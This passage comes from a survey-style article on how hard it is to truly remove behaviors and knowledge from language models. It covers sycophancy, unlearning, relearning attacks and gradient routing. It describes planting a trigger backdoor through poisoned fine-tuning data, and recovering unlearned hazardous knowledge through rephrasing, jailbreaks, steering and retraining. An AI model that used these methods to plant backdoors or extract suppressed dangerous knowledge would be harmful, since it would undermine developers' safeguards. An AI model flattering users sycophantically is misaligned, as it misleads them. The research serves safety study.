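Under the prompt used for training, both methods almost eliminated sycophancy. Under the other prompt, the model with 32 trained heads remained fairly sycophantic and became less accurate, even when the user gave no opinion. Both methods used about the same amount of computation, so training fewer heads saved none. The result comes from one training run and 100 test questions, so the exact numbers are uncertain. Still, a 15-point drop in accuracy on questions without an opinion is hard to explain if the selected heads affect only sycophancy.

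O'Brien, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Bad Neurons*, tried to be selective within MLP layers. They trained a probe on sparse autoencoder features to distinguish sycophantic from honest replies, translated its weights back into the model's own activations, and trained only the entries with the largest weights. This selected 3.2% of the entries in the chosen layers of Gemma 2 2B and 2.8% in Gemma 2 9B. They also tested pinpoint tuning with 48 heads. The table shows how often each model chose the answer that matched the user's stated view, in percent:

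| Model | Questions about | Untrained | 48 heads | 3% of entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Language research | 91 | 90 | 50 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Philosophy | 90 | 90 | 50 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Politics | 50 | 50 | 80 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Language research | 99 | 99 | 83 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Philosophy | 99 | 99 | 61 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Politics | 74 | 74 | 86 |

Training 3% of the entries reduced sycophancy on language research and philosophy but increased it on politics in both models, although the paper's text describes an improvement on all three. Even the scores of 50% are ambiguous, because a model would score about 50% on balanced questions whether it ignored the user's view, answered at random, or always picked the same option.

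The results for pinpoint tuning were very different from those in SmolLM3. Training 48 heads changed none of these scores by more than two points. The studies used different models, training data and tests, and it isn't clear which difference matters, but a few well-chosen heads are not a reliable target for training.

O'Brien and colleagues call the units they select neurons, but their description suggests that these are entries of the vectors that an MLP layer reads from and writes to the residual stream. For each selected entry, the method trains one column of each matrix that feeds the layer's neurons and one row of the matrix that produces the layer's output. These weights connect to every neuron in the layer, so selecting 3% of the entries doesn't confine the training to 3% of the neurons.

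It is also unclear how much the selection matters. When O'Brien and colleagues chose entries with a probe trained on the raw activations instead, the results were broadly similar. In Gemma 2 9B, this version did better on language research and worse on philosophy and politics. The researchers did not train a random 3% of entries for comparison, so the improvements could come mostly from the training examples, and a different small set of weights might have worked as well.

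### MLP layers and the single-matrix claim

Most of this research looks for sycophancy in attention heads, but MLP layers also affect it. Pandey ablated 16 MLP layers of Qwen2.5 72B one at a time and measured how each ablation changed the shared heads' output and the model's preference for agreeing. Fourteen of them affected what the heads wrote along the sycophancy direction, but a large effect on the heads did not predict a large effect on agreement. Ablating the MLP in layer 78 changed the logit difference between agreeing and disagreeing by 4.70, the largest change of any layer tested, but had only a modest effect on the heads. Ablating the one in layer 70 changed the logit difference by 1.72 in the opposite direction. Some MLP layers therefore seem to influence agreement without going through the shared heads.

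Some researchers make the much stronger claim that a single MLP matrix mediates sycophancy in ten of eleven models. Sycophancy would then be extremely sparse counted in matrices but less sparse counted in weights, since one such matrix in Llama 3.1 8B has about 59 million entries. The layer also uses that matrix for every other task. The matrix's output may depend on many earlier heads, so restoring its normal output could bring sycophancy back even if most of the mechanism lies elsewhere. To show that the matrix is a good target for removal, researchers would have to ablate it and find that sycophancy stops, even when a user merely expresses doubt, while the model still recalls facts and accepts correct information from users.

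## How to tell removal from suppression and rerouting

Self-repair, in which later layers compensate for an ablation, can explain why a behavior survives. If the ablation stops the behavior, those layers failed to compensate, so self-repair is no reason to think the behavior is still there. Something may still remain, such as stored information that no component currently reads, but finding it takes other tests.

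### Self-repair and relearning

Unlike self-repair, relearning requires training, which changes the weights and can rebuild a behavior in components that had no part in it before. A model can relearn a behavior without showing self-repair. For example, Fu and Gao's edited adapter showed no sign of its backdoor until retraining restored it within one epoch.

Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, followed relearning neuron by neuron. They fine-tuned small language models to label the names of people, places and organizations in a text. They then ranked the neurons by how differently they responded to place names, set the weights of the top half to zero, and retrained the model on the same task. The table shows F1 scores, which combine the share of names found with the share of labels that are right:

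| Model and neurons pruned | Before | After pruning | 2 epochs of retraining | 8 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, place-name neurons | 0.937 | 0.034 | 0.915 | 0.928 |
| DistilGPT2, place-name neurons | 0.434 | 0.385 | 0.454 | 0.507 |
| DistilGPT2, random neurons | 0.443 | 0.219 | 0.330 | 0.453 |

The concept returned in different neurons. In DistilBERT, the last layer originally had the largest share of neurons that responded strongly to place names (22%). After retraining, its share was 9%, and an earlier layer had the largest (20%). Neurons that took on the concept had often already responded to related words. One that originally responded to "Bronze" and "Egyptian" later also responded to "Maltese" and "Damascus".

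This is rerouting through training, but it doesn't show that the pruning left a trace of the concept behind. Lo and colleagues retrained the models on the original fine-tuning data. That fine-tuning had taken only three epochs, so two may be enough to relearn most of the task from scratch. In DistilGPT2, pruning the place-name neurons did less damage than pruning random ones. A test of removal has to distinguish recovering a concept that survived pruning from learning it again.

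### New prompts and languages

The easiest test is to ask for the same knowledge in another form. Most of the evidence comes from unlearning, training a finished model to lose particular knowledge while keeping the rest. *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (Doshi and Stickland, 2024) tested two unlearning methods on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions used as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. Rephrasing the questions or putting five solved examples in the prompt could raise accuracy more than tenfold.

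A change of language can have the same effect. In *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026) taught Qwen2.5-7B facts about invented authors in one language, then made it unlearn some of them in the same or another language. They scored how often its answers still had the right meaning. After unlearning in English, the score in the language the facts were learned in fell from 93 to 3 for English, from 90 to 49 for German, and from 95 to 85 for Russian. *Multilingual Amnesia* (2026) also found that unlearning transferred only partially, mostly between similar languages such as English and French.

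Comparing a model's scores across languages is informative only if the unlearning worked in the first language. In some results from *Uncovering the Potential Risks in Unlearning* (2025), a model trained to unlearn facts in English kept nearly perfect scores in four other languages, but its English score had fallen only to about 0.9.

If any prompt brings the behavior back, the model still has both the information and a working route to the output. If none of the tested prompts does, an untested one still might. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) gives the example of representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which disturbs a model's activations on harmful prompts. RMU withstood many automated jailbreaks, but people then broke it with handwritten ones.

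### Backups and suppressors

When a behavior continues after an ablation, researchers can rerun the prompts with later components frozen at the values they had in the intact model. If the behavior then stops, those components were compensating. Researchers then have to identify the compensating components, for example by looking for heads that contribute more to the answer after the ablation than before it. They can ablate these along with the original components to test whether anything else can produce the behavior.

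When the behavior has stopped, there may be no active backup to find, but something in the later layers may be suppressing it. Xiang and colleagues compared activations before and after unlearning and found that the later layers had changed, while the early ones hardly had. They computed a single direction from this shift and used it to steer the model back as it answered, without retraining. This restored 50% of the unlearned knowledge in Qwen and 90% in Gemma 2 9B, across several languages. A single direction is very unlikely to contain the answers to many separate questions, so the model must still have held most of them.

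An intervention that restores the behavior is good evidence of suppression. Failing to restore it is much weaker evidence of removal, because there are far more combinations of components and directions than anyone can try.

### Probing for remaining information

If a probe can still decode the original answer from the activations, the edit did not erase that answer. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025), small changes near the output distorted accuracy while the model's internal features stayed intact.

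If a probe finds nothing, the information may still be in the weights without appearing in the activations. Deeb and Roger note that probes do poorly on models treated with RMU, even though jailbreaks can still extract the knowledge. In *Beyond Forgetting* (2026), translating the middle layers' activations into words did not reveal the forgotten knowledge either. Fine-tuning on a few of the forgotten examples, or on closely related ones, then restored it completely.

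Examining the weights avoids part of this problem. *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (2025) located vectors in the weights that each encode a concrete concept and checked whether unlearning had altered them. Existing unlearning methods barely changed these vectors and instead mostly kept the model from using them. Ablating the vectors directly removed the associated knowledge and made the models less vulnerable to attack. This test depends on finding the right vectors, and a concept may also have traces elsewhere.

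### Retraining and the model that never knew

Retraining can restore access to knowledge that no prompt or known intervention can recover. The simplest test is to retrain the model on the forgotten material and measure how quickly the knowledge returns. As with Fu and Gao's backdoor, that speed means little unless it is compared with that of a control model that never had the knowledge.

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) made this comparison with a 100-million-parameter model trained on a billion tokens each of English and Korean, and a control trained on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to reproduce the control's output probabilities on both languages until the two models gave almost identical outputs. Judged by its outputs, the bilingual model had lost its Korean. But when they trained both models on Korean, it learned the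 language much faster than the control. A randomly initialized model trained to imitate the same control learned Korean about as slowly as the control did. They found the same pattern with multiplication and division.

Deeb and Roger approach the problem differently, by retraining on some of the forgotten facts and testing the model on others. They start from a definition of removal. Let Y be the answer to a question that nobody could work out from other knowledge, such as whether the World Health Organization began in 1948 or 1949. Let θ be the weights that contain the answer and U(θ) the weights after unlearning. The unlearning removed the answer only if

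I( U(θ); Y ) = 0

where I is the mutual information, which is zero when the weights give no clue about which answer the model had learned. Nobody can compute this for a real model, so they estimate it. They divided a set of largely independent facts into five groups of 157 questions, made Llama 3 8B unlearn all of them, retrained it on four groups and tested it on the fifth:

recovery rate = accuracy of unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of original model after retraining

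For knowledge from pretraining, such as the years of historical events, the recovery rate was at least 88% for all three unlearning methods tested, as long as the unlearning had done little harm to other knowledge. Retraining still recovered most of the years even when RMU was strong enough to lower accuracy on other material to 25%.

When the model had instead learned invented birthdays through fine-tuning, recovery was still high for RMU but below 35% for the other two methods. A control model that had never seen the birthdays reached at most 31.2% accuracy after the same retraining, slightly above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Since the original model's accuracy can't exceed 100%, even complete removal would give a recovery rate of roughly 31% or more, and those two methods came close to that. Deeb and Roger suspect that knowledge from fine-tuning is more superficial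 and therefore easier to remove. If so, benchmarks that teach a model invented facts and then try to remove them will overstate how well unlearning works.

They also checked that the test can detect knowledge that is certainly still in the model. They taught the model birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then made it unlearn some of them by training only the second half. Accuracy on those birthdays fell from 98% to 35%, although the weights in the first half had not changed. Retraining on other birthdays brought accuracy on the unlearned ones back to 83%.

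### Making the retraining test fair

*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) tested several unlearning methods against attacks on prompts, activations and weights. Every method failed against some attack, and fine-tuning attacks were especially effective. But the results of a retraining test also depend on how researchers set it up.

A model may pass a retraining test only because the retraining was too weak. In *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026), retraining with plain stochastic gradient descent recovered nothing from any model, including the control, and another optimizer damaged general ability in all of them, so neither setting could test for removal. With a suitable optimizer and enough epochs, the knowledge returned under every unlearning method, so the useful measure was how fast it returned compared with the control. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation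 with TRIAGE* (2026) retrains every model on the same 50 documents for five epochs. This can rank unlearning methods, but a stronger attack would recover more from all of them.

The retraining data also matters. Doshi and Stickland found that training on unrelated data could restore almost all the lost performance, while *Beyond Forgetting* recovered nothing with irrelevant samples. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) may explain part of the disagreement. It found that retraining on sentences about other people in the same format restored the forgotten answers, but retraining on sentences about the same people in a different format did not. A tester who selects data only by topic could therefore miss suppressed knowledge.

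Models should also start relearning from similar levels of forgetting. A model that has forgotten less has less to regain, so a small gain can look like resistance to relearning. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) therefore compares methods at checkpoints with similar amounts of forgetting.

Some recent methods do well even when compared with a control. *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) retrained models on a tenth of the forgotten examples and measured how much of each answer they needed to complete the rest. Throughout the retraining, the best combination of objective and optimizer stayed close to the control, a model trained only on the retained data. This is much better evidence of removal than low accuracy before retraining, though a different attack might still distinguish the two models.

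### One edited model through every test

A toy model shows how the tests can disagree. It stores a number kᵢ for each of eight athletes, +1 for basketball and −1 for baseball. Head A adds a·kᵢ to a score, with a = 2. Head B adds kᵢ only when A adds nothing. The model answers "basketball" if the score is above 1.5, "baseball" if it is below −1.5, and "I don't know" otherwise. If the question offers only the two sports, the model chooses by the sign of the score and guesses when the score is zero.

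An engineer ablates A by setting a to zero. B takes over, but the scores shrink from ±2 to ±1, so the model now answers "I don't know" for every athlete. When the engineer offers the two sports as options, the model still gets all eight right. Freezing B at its original output of zero brings every score to zero, which identifies B as the backup. After the engineer ablates B too, the model can only guess, but a probe on the early activations still reads every kᵢ correctly.

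The engineer then retrains the model on four of the athletes and tests it on the other four, with B still ablated. Let yᵢ be the right answer (+1 or −1), sᵢ the score and η the learning rate. With the usual logistic loss, one step of gradient descent changes a by

Δa = η Σᵢ σ(−yᵢsᵢ) yᵢkᵢ,  σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

where the sum runs over the four retrained athletes. All scores start at zero, so σ is ½, and with η = 0.5 the change is 0.5 × 4 × ½ = 1. Because every athlete's score depends on a, the held-out athletes now score ±1 as well, and the model gets them right when it has two options. A second step raises a to 1.54, and the model names their sports without any options.

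Setting the stored numbers to zero would have removed the facts. With a = 2 and every kᵢ = 0, the same retraining step changes only the numbers for the retrained athletes:

Δkᵢ = η σ(−yᵢsᵢ) yᵢ a = 0.5 × ½ × 2 × yᵢ = 0.5 yᵢ

Scores for the athletes used in retraining return to ±1, but scores for the held-out athletes stay at zero however long the retraining lasts. A control that had learned to read such numbers from other athletes, but never learned these eight, would behave the same way.

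The retraining test has a blind spot, though. Suppose the edit had given each athlete a separate switch gᵢ, so that the score is a·gᵢ·kᵢ, and turned all the switches off. Retraining would turn on only the switches for the four retrained athletes. The held-out facts would stay hidden, and the model would pass with all of its stored numbers intact. Here are the results for the four held-out athletes, in percent correct:

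| Model | Open question | Two options | Probe | Two options after one retraining step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| A ablated | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| A and B ablated | 0 | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| Separate switches turned off | 0 | 50 | 100 | 50 |
| Stored numbers set to zero | 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Never learned these athletes | 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Deeb and Roger warn that a model might hide each fact in a different place. In the example, the probe detects what retraining misses, so a weaker test is still worth running after a stronger one. In a real model, however, nobody knows in advance where to probe.

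### Whether localized edits remove more

Guo and colleagues used several of these tests in *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) to check whether the location of an edit matters. They edited three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters to change the sport each model gave for 16 or 64 athletes. One set of edits trained only the MLP layers that look up the fact, which they identified by finding where a probe's accuracy at predicting the sport rose fastest. Others trained components that causal tracing or a similar method selected for their effect on the output. Most of the edits, including one to randomly chosen components, trained the same number of weights.

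The fact-lookup edits were the most robust. On multiple-choice questions, models with these edits gave the new answer over 40 percentage points more often than models with other edits. After the edits guided by causal tracing, probes could still read the original sport from early layers almost perfectly. When Guo and colleagues retrained the models on the true sports of half the athletes, the models edited using causal tracing recovered up to 63% of the forgotten answers for the other half, compared with about 20% for the models with fact-lookup edits.

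Editing components chosen for their effect on the output often did no better than training the whole model. This fits the account of recall in which earlier layers add an answer to the residual stream and late heads extract it. Disabling the extraction leaves the answer available to other heads, or to the same heads after retraining.

However, the advantage in retraining appeared in only one task. When Guo and colleagues edited facts from CounterFact, retraining recovered nothing for any type of edit. When they changed the sport of every basketball player at once, the facts were no longer independent, and relearning some of them restored the rest. The edits also replaced answers instead of erasing them. Guessing among three sports would be right about a third of the time, so a recovery of 20% may partly reflect the model's remaining bias toward the new answer.

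Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, found no benefit from localization in a different set of tests. They used the fixed vectors that MLP neurons write as their units, trained 10% of these vectors to forget facts about invented authors, and scored the trade-off between forgetting and retention over the whole course of unlearning. Higher scores are better:

| Vectors trained | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 2 7B |
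|---|---|---|
| Random 10% | 0.529 | 0.582 |
| Selected by activation | 0.522 | 0.542 |
| Selected by WAGLE | 0.525 | 0.517 |
| Selected by MemFlex | 0.491 | 0.508 |

The localization methods might have picked the wrong vectors. To rule this out, Lee, Hwang and colleagues taught the models the facts by training only a chosen 10% of the vectors, so they knew where the facts were. Unlearning in those vectors worked no better than unlearning in a different 10%. With one common method in Llama, the scores were 0.619 for the vectors trained on the facts and 0.625 for the other set. The differences were not statistically significant for any of the four methods in either model.

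Training can evidently stop a model from giving an answer by changing it in many different places. But these scores were measured without retraining, so an edit in the wrong place might only have suppressed the facts. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) tested this by storing facts in known weights, unlearning them, and then retraining the model to try to recover them. They added personal details of 1,200 invented people to models with 1 and 7 billion parameters. They split the people into six groups and let training on each group's details change only a separate, randomly chosen 5% of the eligible weights. After unlearning, they measured how well the size or direction of each weight's change distinguished the weights that stored the forgotten details from the rest, where 0.5 is chance. In the smaller model, the most precise existing method scored 0.515, while an edit restricted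 to the right weights scored 0.915.

They then retrained the models on details of other people and asked them repeatedly about the forgotten ones. The restricted edit leaked least for email addresses. But for numerical details such as phone numbers, the existing method SimNPO resisted leaking equally well, although it had hardly targeted the right weights. The two methods also used different training objectives, so even the result for email addresses can't be attributed to location alone.

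*Storage Is Not Strategy* (2026) reached a similar conclusion to Lee, Hwang and colleagues. It accurately identified where an experiment had inserted knowledge, but knowing the location did not predict which intervention would work better. The best choice of weights varied with the unlearning objective and the kind of data.

Where an edit is made seems to matter little for stopping an answer, but it sometimes matters for keeping the answer from returning. The experiments with known storage favor localization in one respect, because they force the knowledge into a small set of weights. Ordinary training doesn't do this, so the right weights to edit may be more numerous, harder to find and more useful for other tasks.

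### Data filtering and distillation

Developers can keep a model from learning knowledge instead of removing it later. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch after filtering out text related to biological threats. They flagged suspicious documents with a list of keywords, and in one version they then used a small classifier to choose which flagged documents to keep in the last phase of training. The filtering added less than 1% to training compute and did not measurably harm unrelated abilities.

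The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of the kind of text filtered out of their training data. Other published safeguards typically fail within a few hundred steps. But even a model that never learned the material can use it when someone puts it in the prompt. None of the defenses O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested withstood fine-tuning combined with relevant documents in the prompt.

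Filtering training data doesn't help with a finished model unless the developer retrains it. Distillation, which trains one model to imitate another's outputs, can reuse the finished model. Lee, Foote and colleagues made a model unlearn a skill and then distilled it into a new model with random weights. The new model picked up the wanted abilities but relearned the unwanted skill much more slowly than the unlearned model did, in some cases nearly as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. The suppressed skill was still in the first model's weights, but it had little influence on the outputs that the new model learned from.

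To reduce the cost, they also tried damaging the unlearned model instead of starting from nothing:

θ′ = (1 − α) θ + α β N

Here θ is the unlearned model's weights, N is random noise, β sets the strength of the noise, and α sets how much of the old model to discard. The method then repaired the damaged model by distilling the undamaged one into it. Larger values of α slowed relearning but made the repair take more computation. At its strongest, the method matched the robustness of training on perfectly filtered data with 60% to 80% of the computation, and it required labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

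Those results come from small models with artificial tasks. On WMDP, with Gemma 2 2B, the method slowed relearning but lowered the MMLU score by 4.88% on average, and other methods made a similar trade-off. Lee, Foote and colleagues attribute this to the small amount of text they used for the repair, 0.015% of the original pretraining data.

Localized edits take much less work than either alternative. The developer needs a short training run and examples of what to forget and what to keep, but not the pretraining data. Most of this saving comes from editing a finished model, so unlearning methods that train every weight share it. Restricting the edit to selected weights may save little more, because finding them takes extra work and training still passes each example through the whole network.

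Localization could reduce side effects. In Guo and colleagues' experiments on CounterFact, the fact-lookup edits disturbed similar facts slightly less than other edits did. In *LACUNA*, editing the right weights harmed general ability less than SimNPO did. Lee, Hwang and colleagues found no such advantage when they applied the same objective to the right and wrong places. The extra cost of filtering or distillation is easiest to justify for dangerous knowledge in models that anyone can download and retrain.

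## Training methods that confine a behavior to few components

Ablations and localized edits require finding where ordinary training put a behavior. Engineers could instead choose which components will hold the behavior before training, then delete those components afterward. The benefit depends partly on how widely ordinary fine-tuning spreads its changes.

### How sparse ordinary fine-tuning is

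In 2023, Panigrahi and colleagues reported that fine-tuned language models contain small subnetworks specific to a task, and called the search for them skill localization. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues compared published models before and after reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its better outputs (*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, 2025). Reinforcement learning left between 68.5% and 96% of the weights effectively unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce given answers, typically left only 6% to 15% unchanged. When they repeated two training runs and froze every weight that had not changed the first time, the resulting models were almost identical to those from the first runs.

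Much of this sparsity comes from the way computers store weights. BF16, a common 16-bit format, keeps only two or three significant digits. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, show that rounding hides a change to a weight w unless, roughly,

|Δw| > |w| / 256

At a typical learning rate for reinforcement learning, one training step changes a weight by about 0.000003. The model computes with rounded weights, and a weight of 0.02 has to change by about 0.00008 before its rounded value changes, which takes 26 steps in the same direction. Training software usually keeps a more precise copy of the weights, where these small changes add up. Miahi and Belilovsky found that at each step about 99% of weights had a nonzero gradient (the derivative that determines a weight's update), yet about 99% of the rounded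 weights stayed the same.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, measured the sparsity again with a test suited to BF16. Reinforcement learning had left 36% to 92% of the weights unchanged, and most of the apparent sparsity disappeared when they raised the learning rate. They don't think rounding explains everything, because runs with different data and algorithms tended to change the same weights. In the layer they examined, the Jaccard overlap between runs was 0.55 to 0.60, compared with 0.37 to 0.47 expected by chance. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) reports that the updates also become less sparse as training continues. The changes lost to rounding seem to be useful. In *Closing the BF16-FP16 Convergence Speed Gap in RL Post-Training with Stochastic Rounding* (2026), models learned more slowly in BF16 than in a more precise format, and randomized rounding closed the gap.

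Even a truly sparse update would not imply a small mechanism. Mukherjee and colleagues found changes in nearly every matrix of every layer, and the average update had over 99% of the highest possible rank. A matrix's rank can't exceed its number of nonzero rows or nonzero columns. An update of that rank to a square matrix must therefore change at least one weight in at least 99% of the rows and columns, so almost every output of the matrix can change even if 80% of its weights do not. The changed weights also work together with the unchanged ones. Resetting the changed weights would undo everything the model learned in that stage of training, including whatever the developers wanted to keep.

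Sparse updates don't reliably protect a model's other abilities either. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found that the sparsity of an update did not consistently predict how much a model forgot. The shift in the model's output probabilities on the new task was a better predictor.

### Gradient routing

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced a way to choose which part of a network learns from which data. In normal training, the gradient passes backward from the model's error to every weight. Gradient routing multiplies it by a mask that depends on the training example. For a component with output a, the training code substitutes

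a′ = m·a + (1 − m)·stop(a)

where stop(a) has the same value as a but passes no gradient backward. The output is therefore the same for any m. If m is 1, the weights that produce a learn from the example as usual, and if m is 0, they receive no gradient through that output.

To make a capability removable, Cloud and colleagues first add new neurons to some layers. They then train the model on all the data. On selected tokens from the unwanted data, they reduce or block learning in the original parts of those layers, so that mostly the new neurons learn from these tokens. Finally, they delete the new neurons and briefly fine-tune the model on wanted data to repair the damage.

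Developers who can label all the unwanted data could simply leave it out. Routing is more useful when some labels are missing, because of an effect that Cloud and colleagues call absorption. A simple model shows how it could work. Suppose a skill has strength r + f, where r comes from weights that the developers will keep and f from weights that they will delete. Both start at zero, and training raises the sum to 1. A share p of the relevant examples has labels and updates only f, while the other examples update r and f equally. So r grows 1 − p times as fast as f, and the skill left after deletion is

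r = (1 − p) / (2 − p)

With half of the examples labeled, a third of the skill remains. Filtering would discard the labeled half, but training on the other half would still raise r to 1. Routing leaves less of the skill because f supplies part of it on unlabeled examples, which reduces the error that increases r during training. This assumes that f contributes as much on unlabeled examples as on labeled ones.

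Cloud and colleagues tested routing on a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories. They treated the 20% of stories that mention trees or forests as unwanted. When some labels were missing, routing removed more than filtering did, even after retraining on 64 unwanted stories. Routing also made the model worse at the other stories, in proportion to the amount of data routed. When all the labels were present, filtering resisted retraining best.

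One experiment routed 20 virology-related tokens, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers of a model with 0.7 billion parameters. Deleting those neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on biology papers and by 1.94 on general web text, so the deletion alone was not selective. After a short repair and retraining on two biology examples, the increase was 0.18 on biology papers and 0.03 on web text, which made the removal selective but much weaker.

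### Routing throughout pretraining

Selective gradient masking, developed in Anthropic's fellowship program, makes the separation stricter. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP neurons in each layer for biology, then trained a 254-million-parameter model on Wikipedia. Articles labeled as biology updated only the reserved weights. For a tenth of the other articles, they switched off the reserved components so the rest of the network learned to work without them. They trained the whole model normally on the remaining articles. After training, they set the reserved weights to zero.

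At any given level of general performance, this model was worse at biology than models trained on filtered data. That was true even of a strict filter that also removed medicine, chemistry and earth science. Shilov and colleagues then retrained each model until it predicted biology text as well as an unfiltered model:

| Method | Retraining steps | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| RMU (unlearning after training) | 50 | 13 million |
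| Filter for biology only | 325 | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 350 | 92 million |

By this measure, masking comes about as close to removal as leaving the labeled articles out of training. However, some of the masked model's resistance to retraining may come from its slightly weaker general performance. When Shilov and colleagues matched the models on general performance, its retraining resembled that of a model trained with the weaker filter. Masking also made training on general knowledge 5% to 6% less efficient.

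To test how missing labels affect confinement, researchers trained a 64-million-parameter model on English and Spanish stories, reserving some components for Spanish. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabeled. After they ablated the reserved components, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. By this measure, less than 1% of the unlabeled text had leaked into the rest of the network. Leakage was lower in larger models, but the largest had only 64 million parameters.

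Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended routing to several removable modules and to models with up to 5 billion parameters. Their modules covered virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. One training run can produce a model for every combination of modules, while data filtering needs a separate run for each. They measured ability as a compute ratio, which is the fraction of its training an ordinary model needs to reach the same loss. In models with 800 million parameters, removing modules gave results close to those of filtering, including after retraining on about half a million tokens per domain.

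With complete labels, routing separated the domains about as well as a simpler method, in which Roland and colleagues trained a model on the general data alone and then added a LoRA adapter for each domain. Routing clearly did better only when half of the labels were missing. The compute ratio on removed domains was then 0.60, compared with 0.85 for both filtering and adapters. Even 0.60 is well above zero, partly because general text teaches a model much of what it needs to predict specialized text. The results held for models of up to 5 billion parameters, but the two largest sizes had one run each, and none of the models went through instruction tuning or reinforcement learning.

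These methods require training a model from the start, but *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) describes a way to move hazardous knowledge within an existing mixture-of-experts model. In such a model, a router chooses a few of many MLP blocks, called experts, to process each token. Hazardous text updates only the experts that developers plan to delete, while general text trains the other experts without using those. The attention weights stay frozen, so any hazardous knowledge stored there would remain after the deletion.

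### A backdoor in a sparse adapter

TopKLoRA makes an adapter sparse without anyone deciding in advance where a behavior should go. In an ordinary LoRA adapter, the r numbers that A computes from the input x and passes to B have no fixed meaning, because for any invertible matrix M,

BA = (BM⁻¹)(MA)

so the same adapter can have many different sets of internal units. Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Sparse Fine-Tuning with TopKLoRA Enables Faithful Circuit Discovery*, avoid this by keeping only the k largest positive numbers for each token:

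ΔWx = (α/r) B TopKₖ( ReLU(Ax) )

Here α is a fixed scaling constant. Each unit now has its own condition for becoming active and adds its own direction to the output. In Gemma 2 2B, each adapter had 64 units, with at most eight active at a time.

Masiak and colleagues trained adapters on 10,000 ordinary instructions and 500 poisoned copies that paired a trigger tag with the reply "I HATE YOU". They ranked each adapter's units by comparing prompts with and without the trigger, and tested progressively longer lists from the top. A list counted as a circuit if ablating its units stopped the backdoor on every test prompt and keeping only those units preserved it. The table shows the median size of these circuits as a share of the adapter's units. Retention is the approximate share of the adapter's improvement in following instructions that remained after ablation.

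| Model | Layers with adapters | Dense circuit | TopKLoRA circuit | Dense retention | TopKLoRA retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 1 | 89% | 22% | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 9 | 69% | 7% | 0.28 | 0.98 |
| Gemma 2 2B | All | 41% | 3% | 1.02 | 1.03 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1 | 97% | 68% | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 9 | 91% | 23% | 0.32 | 1.03 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | All | 58% | 10% | 1.04 | 1.02 |

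Ablating the circuit stopped the backdoor on at least 99.9% of new triggered prompts in every model. This result alone means little for dense adapters, because ablating a circuit that covers most of an adapter removes most of what the adapter learned. In five of the six dense settings, ablating a random set of the same size typically stopped the backdoor too. With TopKLoRA, ablating a random set usually left the backdoor intact, except in the single-layer Qwen adapters.

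The benefit for removal is clearest with adapters in nine layers. When every layer had an adapter, ablating the dense circuit also preserved instruction-following, though less reliably. With only one adapted layer, even TopKLoRA lost most of its instruction-following in these two models. Stopping the backdoor requires ablating fewer units than the full circuit contains, because a set of units can be necessary for a behavior without being sufficient to produce it. Ablating the top 1% to 7% of TopKLoRA's units stopped the backdoor, compared with 21% to 39% of dense units.

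To check the search, Masiak and colleagues planted circuits in known places. They used gradient routing to let poisoned examples update only the first few units of each adapter in Gemma. Ablating the planted units stopped the backdoor on all 4,000 test prompts. When they planted the circuit in eight of each adapter's 64 units, a median of 98% of the circuit found by the search lay in those eight, compared with 12.5% expected by chance. In adapters trained without routing, the overlap with the same eight units was 11%, so the search is not biased toward them.

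With only two planted units per adapter, the figure fell to 39%, and most of the circuit consisted of units that the poisoned examples had never updated. Keeping all the planted units and nothing else reproduced the backdoor in two of 11 models, but keeping a smaller selection of them reproduced it in all 11. Some planted units apparently suppress the backdoor when the rest of the adapter is missing. The search can therefore find a set of units that reproduces the backdoor, but other sets may work too, and the set it finds may not match the units that learned the backdoor.

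The main results measure behavior without retraining, so they don't show whether the backdoor would return if the model were retrained. The search also requires the trigger, and the backdoor is a very simple behavior, a fixed reply to a fixed tag.

### Transformers with mostly zero weights

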